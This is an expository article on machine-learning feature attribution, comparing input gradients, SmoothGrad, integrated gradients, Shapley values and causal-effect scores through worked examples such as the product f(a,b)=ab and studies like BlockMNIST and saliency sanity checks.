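# Input gradients, average causal effects and self-explaining models: what each attribution method measures, and in what sense it is exact or robust

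## Attribution scores, interventions and the example used throughout

Feature attribution is a set of techniques for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and gives each part of the input a number meant to express how much that part mattered to the output. Developers use these numbers to debug models, and a doctor might use them to see which region of a scan led the model to suggest a diagnosis.

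Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and their scores don't all measure the same thing. Input gradients measure how fast the output changes when one part of the input moves slightly. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the output among the parts. An average causal effect compares the mean output when one part is set to a chosen value with a reference level. Self-explaining models need no separate method, because they compute their output as a sum of stated terms, and those terms serve as the explanation. The methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the parts of the input in the same order. Some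 of that disagreement is error, but much of it arises because the methods measure different things.

### The model and its features

A trained model is a function that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and returns a number $f(x)$. Each $x_i$ is a feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, a token (a word or piece of a word, which a language model first turns into numbers), or one column of a table, like a patient's age. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, determine how it computes the output from the input.

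A classifier returns several numbers, one raw score for each class it can choose. These raw scores are the logits. The image network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained had learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so it computes 1,000 logits $S_c$ for every picture. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

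To explain a prediction, one has to choose which output to explain, such as the logit or the probability of a class. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit when they searched for images typical of a class, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the logit for "cat" has fallen. The choice also matters for attribution, because a feature that affects only the logits of other classes can change the probability of "dog" without changing its logit.

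Explaining a model leaves its trained weights fixed and varies only the input. Training also relies on derivatives, but it uses the derivative of the error with respect to the weights to determine how to change them. Retraining the model without some feature would produce a different function, and facts about that function may not hold for the original.

### Derivatives, baselines and averages

An attribution score is the number $\phi_i$ that a method gives to feature $i$ for one output. For a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \ldots + w_nx_n + c$, there is an obvious place to start: raise $x_i$ by one and the output rises by $w_i$, whatever values the other features have. A deep network has no such weight for each feature. It does have a derivative at each input where the function is smooth,

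$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{f(x_1, \ldots, x_i + \varepsilon, \ldots, x_n) - f(x)}{\varepsilon},$$

which plays the part of the weight in a tiny neighbourhood of $x$. The vector of all $n$ derivatives is the input gradient. It needs no second input to compare with.

Most other scores need a baseline. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define a baseline as a reference input $x'$ that represents the absence of a cause. They argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. The attribution therefore explains the difference $f(x) - f(x')$. For image models, they suggest a black image, on which the network's prediction is close to neutral. A baseline is harder to choose for tabular data, because zero is not a neutral value for features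 such as blood pressure.

The reference can also be an average. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares $f(x)$ with the expected output $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ over a distribution of inputs, which suits a question like "why is this applicant's score so far from the usual one?" This distribution is called the background distribution, and in practice it is often a sample of the training data. It can also be used to fill in features that a method leaves out. For example, one can keep $x_1$ at its actual value, draw the remaining features from the background distribution, run the model, and repeat until the mean output stabilizes.

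### Setting a feature and observing it

The averaging procedure has an exact counterpart in the theory of causation. A structural causal model is a list of equations, one per variable, each computing the variable from its direct causes and from outside noise. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a small one:

$$z = f_Z(u_Z), \qquad x = f_X(z, u_X), \qquad y = f_Y(x, u_Y)$$

Here $x$ might be a treatment, $y$ the patient's response and $z$ something that affects how much treatment the patient gets. The intervention $do(x = x_0)$ replaces the middle equation with $x = x_0$ and leaves the other two unchanged. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the arrows into $x$ disappear. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as surgery on the model, and warns that acting on a variable differs fundamentally from observing it. If we only observe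 that a patient received the treatment, that is evidence about $z$, but it is no longer evidence if we gave the treatment to everybody.

An example from Janzing and colleagues shows the difference between observing a feature's value and setting it. Two features are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and the model returns the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Among inputs where $x_2$ is 1, the output is always 1. If we instead set $x_2$ to 1 and leave $x_1$ unchanged, the average output is 1/2, the same as when we set $x_2$ to 0. So $x_2$ has no effect on the output, even though it predicts it perfectly.

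To speak of interventions on a neural network, one has to treat the network as a causal system. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, do this by reading each neuron as a variable and each layer's computation as a set of causal equations, with arrows running from one layer to the next. Substituting the hidden layers away leaves the outputs as functions of the inputs. They also assume that the inputs don't cause one another, though the inputs may share a cause in whatever produced the data. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, but somebody can paint one patch of a picture an odd colour and the pixels next to it stay as they were. Under that assumption an intervention on one input leaves the distribution of the others untouched, and

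$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_1, \ldots, X_{i-1}, \alpha, X_{i+1}, \ldots, X_n)],$$

with the other features drawn together from the background distribution. This is the averaging procedure of the previous paragraphs with one feature held at $\alpha$. The assumption fails for some recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and may take their own last output as the next input. Setting an early value there changes the later ones, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues rerun the sequence from the point of intervention.

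One can also intervene without averaging, by changing a single feature of a single input and keeping the others at their actual values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the resulting change in output an individual causal effect. They point out that this effect, divided by the size of the change in the feature, approaches the derivative as that change shrinks. The derivative and the average effect therefore both describe interventions on the model, but they differ in how far the feature moves and in what happens to the other features.

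### Effects on the model and effects in the world

All of these interventions happen inside a computer. Janzing and colleagues therefore give each feature two symbols, one for the true property of the object and one for the number that someone plugs into the algorithm. The two normally agree, but an intervention changes only the number. We can therefore compute the average above without knowing how the true properties influence each other. It is enough that the inputs cause the output. Cause and effect in the model may even be the reverse of those in the world. A disease causes its symptoms, while in a diagnostic model the symptoms cause the verdict "disease". *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) holds that the model's causal structure has, a priori, nothing to do with the world's.

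The best-known case in which an attribution score differs from the effect of an intervention comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s a project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a newer kind of model, a sum of readable terms, to 14,199 of the patients with 46 features each, and found the same pattern. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment their risk would have been much higher.

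The score for asthma in such a model means that changing this entry from no to yes lowers the predicted risk, which anyone can verify by running the model. It doesn't mean that asthma protects people with pneumonia, which is false. The score was useful because doctors who read it as a fact about the model could see that the model was unsafe for deciding whom to admit. Caruana and colleagues proposed deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects that this treats only a symptom. The users wanted to know what would happen if they sent a patient home instead of following the usual practice, but the model predicted outcomes under the usual practice. The objection seems right to the extent that the same problem can affect terms that look plausible, which no doctor would think to correct.

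Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of a model fitted to data on ice-cream sales and drownings. Raising the sales figure raises the number of drownings the model predicts, although ice-cream sales don't cause drownings. They then work out when an input with a non-zero average effect on the model is a direct cause of the actual outcome. The data must contain every relevant variable and none that is a consequence of the outcome. The model must reproduce the true conditional probabilities exactly, and the statistical dependences in the data must match the causal graph.

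That requirement is hard for a hospital database to meet. The pneumonia data, for instance, did not record intensive care. Cheng and colleagues allow some of these gaps by accepting a recorded feature as a substitute for an unrecorded cause that it drives. Asthma seems to qualify, since it led to intensive care. So even when inferring a cause from a score is permitted, the inference can mislead a doctor about whom to admit.

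Loose wording makes the two questions easy to confuse. Sarpong and Commey list claims from applied papers that they consider unsupported, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by $\phi_i$, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They object to both because assumptions about how the data arose are missing, but only the second claim needs them. The first is about the model and is often false, which a single run of the model can show.

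Which question is the right one depends on the application. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared credit scoring with biological discovery and found that a different way of handling absent features worked better for each. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still treats the trade-off between the two aims as a basic design choice for attribution.

### The product of two features

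A function small enough to check by hand is enough to separate the competing questions. Let

$$f(a, b) = ab,$$

with $a$ and $b$ independent and each uniform on $[-1, 1]$. The input to explain is $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the output is 0.25, and the baseline is $(0, 0)$, where the output is 0. Products are a favourite test in this literature, and both Chattopadhyay and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey use one. The reason is that neither factor does anything alone: if $b$ is 0, no change to $a$ has any effect.

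The set-up removes several complications. The average output over the background distribution is 0, the same as the output at the baseline, so both kinds of reference leave 0.25 to explain. Because $a$ and $b$ are independent, observing one carries no information about the other, and setting a feature gives the same average as observing it. There is also no hidden mechanism to discover, since the whole model is on the page. People who know everything about this function can still disagree about how much $a$ mattered, because they may mean any of these:

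- How sensitive is the output to $a$ at this input?
- How much of the 0.25 belongs to $a$, and how much to $b$?
- What is the average output when someone sets $a$ to 0.5 and $b$ varies as usual, and how does that compare with the average over all settings of $a$?
- Which terms did the model add to reach 0.25?

The last question applies only to a model that adds terms, and a product has none until someone chooses a way to write it as a sum. The answer to the second depends on the baseline. If the baseline moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0)$, there is still 0.25 to account for, but only $b$ differs between the two inputs. Sarpong and Commey call this kind of divergence "disagreement without error".

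The words "exact" and "robust" are also ambiguous. An attribution may be "exact" in that its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness. It may also be exact in that an algorithm computes a defined quantity without sampling error, or in that the explanation consists of the terms the model itself added. Some researchers reserve the word for a guarantee that holding certain features fixed keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. Such a set of fixed features is called a sufficient reason. "Robust" can mean that the scores change little when the input changes little, that they change little when the model is retrained, or that they resist an adversary who tries to alter the explanation without altering the prediction.

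## Input gradients: how the output responds to a very small change

For the product $f(a, b) = ab$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is $a$. At the input $(0.5, 0.5)$, the input gradient gives both features a score of 0.5. Raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output from 0.25 to 0.30, which is exactly the 0.05 that the score implies. Raising both features by 0.1 raises the output by 0.11, while the gradient implies 0.10. The error grows when both features change by more. Setting both to 0 lowers the output by 0.25, while the gradient implies a drop of 0.50.

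### A score without a baseline

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient to explain single predictions. If a classifier returns the probability $p(x)$ of a class, they explain its prediction at $x_0$ with the input gradient $\nabla p(x_0)$. A positive entry means that slightly increasing that feature raises the probability.

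One study computed input gradients for a model that predicts which chemical compounds cause mutations. Compounds containing an epoxide, a small reactive ring, usually do. Almost all the non-steroids with an epoxide had a positive gradient for this feature, while almost all the steroids with an epoxide had a gradient just below zero. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides don't have this effect in steroids, but nobody had given the model that fact. A single importance score per feature for the whole dataset would have hidden the exception.

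Simonyan and colleagues took the idea to deep image networks. Near a given image $I_0$ they replaced the logit of class $c$ by its first-order Taylor approximation,

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

and treated the size of each entry of $w$ as the importance of a pixel. For colour images they kept the largest of the three channel values. The resulting picture is a saliency map. They also used such maps as the starting point for locating objects in a 2013 competition, and missed the object in 46.4% of test images with five guesses each. The winner's error was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on object locations and Simonyan and colleagues had used only image labels.

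The main argument for using the gradient is that it requires only a choice of output, with no baseline, background distribution or sampling. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes derivatives for training, yields all $n$ scores to machine precision in one backward pass. Baehrens and colleagues write that the explanation "follows the given model precisely by definition". Even if the model is wrong near an outlier in its training data, the gradient correctly describes how the model behaves there.

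The gradient also doesn't depend on where a feature's scale starts. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that compute the same function, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients were identical, but gradient × input, a popular variant that multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, gave the two networks different maps. The gradient does depend on a feature's units. The derivative with respect to a patient's age is one twelfth as large when age is measured in months instead of years, so a ranking of a table's columns by raw gradient partly reflects their units.

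### Noisy maps and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like static, with bright pixels scattered over the background. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the derivative may fluctuate so fast that its value at one point means little, although the scattered pixels might instead be central to the network's decision. As evidence of fluctuation, the paper reports an experiment that gradually changed an image by a total amount too small for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially. Most image networks use the ReLU function, $\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, which has a kink at 0, so the derivative can jump from one tiny region to the next.

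Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients at $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested averaging gradients over a small box around the input to reduce the effect of outliers.

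Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare with. The averaged maps look cleaner, but that is weak evidence that they describe the network better. With enough copies, SmoothGrad computes the gradient of a blurred version of $f$, its mean over the noise, rather than the gradient of $f$ itself. In the product example, the noise in $b$ averages out, so the blurring has no effect and the score of $a$ stays at 0.5. In photographs, noise can push pixels beyond the valid range of brightness. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining static to these invalid copies, and puts the proportion as high as 12.6%.

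### Where the function is flat

The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the output rose from 0 to 1 as $x$ increased from 0 to 2. This is an example of saturation, where a feature has had a large effect but a small change in it no longer makes a difference.

Baehrens and colleagues discussed the problem in 2009, using an example with three clusters of points in a row, the middle one in a class of its own. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero. The second derivatives still show that the horizontal direction matters, without favouring left or right. On a flat stretch like the one at $x = 2$, the second derivatives are zero too, and Baehrens and colleagues accepted that a gradient could give no meaningful explanation there. SmoothGrad helps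 only if some of the noisy copies of the input land on the slope. With $\sigma = 0.5$, about 2.3% of the copies of $x = 2$ fall below 1, so the averaged score is 0.023. Integrated gradients average the derivative along a path from a baseline, so they need a baseline, which the plain gradient does not.

The zero gradient at $x = 2$ is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since a tiny change in $x$ there does not affect the output. It is a mistake, though, to read the zero as "this feature did not matter", which is what a dark patch on a saliency map suggests to most people.

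Classifiers saturate at their last step as well. The derivative of a class probability is

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k\Big),$$

and when the network is nearly certain of class $c$, the two terms in the bracket almost cancel. The most confident predictions then get the faintest maps. That is a reason to differentiate the logit instead, as Simonyan and colleagues did, but the logit has a problem of its own.

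### Adding one function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that a classifier's predictions don't determine its logits. Take any function $g(x)$ and add it to the logit of every class. The new probabilities are

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_k e^{S_k(x)}} = P_c(x),$$

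the same as before. The gradient of each logit, however, is now $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything. Choose $g = -S_{\text{dog}}$, and the logit for "dog" is 0 for every image. Its saliency map is blank everywhere, while the network recognises dogs as well as ever.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image network. The attribution maps come from Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients. After an alteration that left all the probabilities intact, the maps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, regardless of where the football was. The maps computed from probabilities did not change.

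This is easy to fix, because $g$ drops out of the difference between two logits, such as $S_{\text{dog}} - S_{\text{cat}}$, and out of the gradient of a probability or its logarithm. But Srinivas and Fleuret show that those gradients are also only loosely tied to the model's behaviour. Adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the training loss changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but changes its slope by up to $\epsilon m$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1{,}000{,}000$, two models whose losses differ by at most 0.001 can have slopes that differ by 1,000.

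Ordinary networks aren't trained with such functions hidden inside them, and their gradients do tend to highlight objects, though nothing in the predictions requires it. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that, as a side effect, training turns the logits into a rough model of the images themselves, with $e^{S_c(x)}$ roughly proportional to how common an image like $x$ is in class $c$. The logit gradient would then point towards more typical members of the class.

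To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that either strengthened or weakened this correspondence. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy fell. Strengthening the correspondence made the gradients better at finding dispensable pixels, and weakening it made them worse. Gradients from a strengthened network also identified the ordinary network's dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. A saliency map's usefulness therefore cannot come simply from being the exact derivative of the model it explains. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers.

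### Gradients on an uninformative block

Testing whether large gradients mark the features a network relies on requires a task where the answer is known beforehand. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces one called BlockMNIST. Each image has two 28 × 28 pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same in every image and so carries no information about the class. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

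The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of normally trained networks were large on both blocks. Shah and colleagues also trained networks with adversarial training, which makes the small change to each training image that most damages the prediction before the network learns from it. The gradients of these networks were large on the digit and nearly absent from the pattern.

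Shah and colleagues attribute the result for normally trained networks to feature leakage. In other images, the digit appears where this image has the pattern, so the network must be sensitive to digit-like strokes in both places. When they fixed the digit at the top in every image, the gradients of normally trained networks concentrated on the digit.

In a simplified version, an input has ten features. One of the first five is informative, and the rest are all zero. A model that adds up the first five classifies perfectly, and its derivative is 1 at all five positions, though only one of them contributed to the output. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one very wide hidden layer. There is a classifier, of the kind that training tends towards, whose loss gradient is equally large on every block where the signal could have been and zero on the blocks where it never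 appears. In an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, a normally trained network behaved this way, while the gradient of an adversarially trained one singled out the right position.

Drawing a faint digit over the pattern would probably change the output, and the gradient correctly reflects that. Shah and colleagues concede that this seems natural in hindsight. But a person looking at the map would still wrongly conclude that the network had used the pattern in this image.

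The problem also occurs with photographs. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, Shah and colleagues retrained networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients, and again on only those with the smallest. When they kept less than 40% of the pixels, the small-gradient pixels gave the higher accuracy. With gradients from adversarially trained networks, the large-gradient pixels gave the higher accuracy, as expected. The same was true of gradients from a smaller, normally trained network on photographs of house numbers, so the failure depends on the network and the data. The test also assumes that a retrained network picks up the same features as the original. The BlockMNIST result doesn't need this assumption, so it is stronger evidence.

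### Why robust training cleans up the gradient

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes an explanation for why robust networks have gradients that resemble the object in the picture. Natural images form a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible arrangements of pixels. A small step along this surface leads to another plausible image, while a step off it adds meaningless noise. The paper claims that a network has a recognisable gradient when it is much less sensitive to steps off the surface than to steps along it.

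Part of this is a theorem, and the idea of the proof is short. For a small random step $u$, the change in output is approximately $\nabla f \cdot u$. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. If one keeps only the part of the noise that leaves the surface, it is $\sigma^2\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2$, where $\nabla^{\text{off}} f$ is the part of the gradient pointing off the surface. The ratio of the two,

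$$\frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2},$$

is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. Robustness to off-surface noise and a gradient lying along the surface are therefore the same property. A second theorem concerns the best possible classifier for a given distribution of data. Its gradient is zero on distractors, meaning parts of the image that are independent of the class, such as the background when cats and dogs appear in the same places.

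It is less certain why ordinary robust training should produce this property. A penalty on the size of the gradient applies equally in all directions. The network needs some slope along the surface to tell the classes apart, so shrinking the gradient there reduces accuracy, while shrinking it off the surface does not. Srinivas and colleagues make this argument but say they have no rigorous proof.

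Their experiments fit it well. On CIFAR-10 they trained networks with several robustness methods at increasing strength. Sensitivity to off-surface noise fell first, while sensitivity along the surface stayed about constant. With even stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. They also measured how closely the gradients resembled those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates which direction of change makes an image more probable. The resemblance rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. The same peak appeared on a smaller version of ImageNet.

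So more robustness doesn't always give a better map, and the best maps came from networks that had kept their accuracy. But the score measures how closely a map resembles a diffusion model's gradients, and a map can score well without showing what the classifier used. Robust training also produces a different network, and its clean gradient doesn't explain the original network's noisy one.

### Maps that survive random weights

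A more basic requirement is that a map should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block from the output to the input, comparing the new maps with the original ones after each step. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

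| Method | What happened to the map when the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation (discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back) | Stayed almost the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) | Stayed almost the same |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Still showed the outline of the object, but the ranking of the signed scores was lost almost at once |

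Guided backpropagation was popular because its pictures are sharp. Adebayo and colleagues found that these pictures closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that involves no training. Gradient × input keeps the image's outline because it multiplies the gradient by the image, so even a random gradient produces a noisy copy of the image.

Later work disputed how much the test proves. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave backpropagation unmodified respond to random weights, but found that the results depend on the method of randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results also depend on the data. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation also passed on these images, so this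 test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient. A photograph of a single bird may be a poor test because a trained network and an edge detector would both highlight the bird.

The checks by Adebayo and colleagues can expose a map that ignores the model, but passing them doesn't show that a map is a good explanation. Adebayo and colleagues note that the gradient of a random linear model is white noise, so it changes whenever the weights do, as the checks require. The plain gradient also passes the checks and still highlights the uninformative block in BlockMNIST.

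### Gradients in language models

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Backpropagation gives one derivative for each of those numbers, and an attribution method has to combine them into one score per token. A common choice is gradient × input, which multiplies each number by its derivative and adds up the products. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as a comparison method across six models, and describes the score as a token's marginal influence under an infinitesimal change. However, a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can, because a tiny step away from the embedding of "good" normally gives numbers that don't match any word. The derivative is still exact, but it describes the model's response to embeddings that a user can't produce by typing.

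Other problems with gradients carry over from image models to language models, or get worse. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) observes that plain gradient maps are often noisy. It also notes that most gradient methods explain a single number, such as the logit of one token, although the model returns a distribution over its whole vocabulary, and it proposes a variant that explains the distribution. A language model also writes an answer in many steps, each with its own attribution, and noise can accumulate over these steps, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). *GrAInS* (2025) uses attribution to find the tokens through which to steer a model. It compared several gradient methods and got the most reliable results from integrated gradients.

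Saturation in these models comes from their attention layers, which use a softmax to compute the proportions in which they mix information from different tokens. When one proportion is close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues based on the view that this is a major reason why gradients fail in language models. GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it uses the derivative of a softmax whose scores have been divided by 2. For two tokens whose scores differ by 6, this makes the derivative about nine times as large.

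GIM also halves the derivative where attention multiplies two computed quantities. The product $ab$ shows why. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, gradient × input gives each feature 0.25, and the two scores add up to 0.5, twice the output. With halved derivatives, each feature gets 0.125, so the scores add up to the output, 0.25. But the halved derivative no longer measures the model's sensitivity. Raising $a$ by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the output, whereas the halved derivative gives 0.025.

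## Integrated gradients and Shapley values: dividing the output among the features

Halving the derivatives makes the gradient × input scores of $ab$ add up to the output, but the halved derivatives no longer measure sensitivity. Supporters of integrated gradients and Shapley values accept this tradeoff for every model. They think an explanation should account for the whole difference between the output and a baseline output, with each score being one feature's share.

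Sundararajan and colleagues think this matters most when people use the model's numerical output and not just its top-ranked class, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. If a customer's premium is 300 dollars above the baseline, the scores are dollar amounts that add up to 300. One can also add up the scores of a group of features. In a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a biological target, they attributed 46% of one molecule's score to pairs of bonded atoms and −3% to all other pairs. In a related network, several atoms had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours, which led them to discover a flaw in the network's design.

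### Properties that a division should have

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they did not trust experiments to separate good methods from bad ones. If a picture's score falls after someone scrambles the pixels with the highest attributions, the attributions may be good, or the network may never have met such a picture before. So they wrote down properties that a method ought to have and looked for a method that has them. The usual list is now:

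- Completeness: the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the output minus the baseline output.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently their designers built them.
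- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient lacks sensitivity because it is 0 where the saturated function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is flat. With baseline 0 and input 2, a complete method has to give the single feature a score of 1, since $f(2) - f(0) = 1$.

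### Integrated gradients: averaging the slope along a line

Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha,$$

the distance that the feature travels times its average slope on the way. In the saturated example the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, the distance is 2, and the score is 1.

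To see why the scores always add up, let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point of the line. The chain rule gives its slope,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big),$$

and the integral of each term from 0 to 1 is one feature's score. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of the whole sum is $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$.

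For $f(a, b) = ab$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$, which rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and averages 0.25. Multiplying this average by the change in $a$, 0.5, gives a score of 0.125 for $a$. The same calculation gives 0.125 for $b$, so the scores total 0.25.

Integrated gradients require the derivatives to exist at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. In ordinary networks they usually do, but $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink wherever $x_1 = x_2$, which includes every point on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that integrated gradients are undefined in that case.

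A program approximates the integral by a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct one, and they advise developers to compare the total with $f(x) - f(x')$ and add points if the two don't match. This comparison tests the numerical integration but not whether the shares are right, because integrating along any other path from the baseline to the input gives the same total. For example, if $a$ moves from 0 to 0.5 before $b$ does, the output stays at 0 while $a$ moves because $b$ is still 0, so $a$ gets nothing and $b$ gets the entire 0.25.

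### Shapley values: averaging over orders

Changing $b$ first would give $a$ the entire 0.25 instead. The Shapley value averages over both orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide the joint earnings of the players in a cooperative game, and here the features take the part of the players. With input $(a, b)$ and baseline $(a', b')$, the score of the first feature is

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(a, b') - f(a', b')\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(a, b) - f(a', b)\big].$$

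In the product example, the first bracket is $0 - 0$ and the second is $0.25 - 0$, so $a$ gets 0.125, as before.

With $n$ features there are $n!$ orders. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in a set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

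where $N$ is the set of all features. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so programs often sample them instead of running through them all.

### Where the two divisions differ

With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. Integrated gradients follow the diagonal between them, and the Shapley value averages over the two routes along the edges. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proved that the two methods agree when the model is a sum of differentiable functions of single features or a product in which each feature appears once. The methods therefore also agree on any sum of such terms. They can differ when a product contains a squared feature, as in x₁²x₂.

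| Function (baseline all zeros) | Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| $ab^2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.042 and 0.083 | 0.0625 and 0.0625 |
| $\min(a, b)$ | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $(a + b)^3$ | (2, 1) | 27 | 18 and 9 | 17 and 10 |

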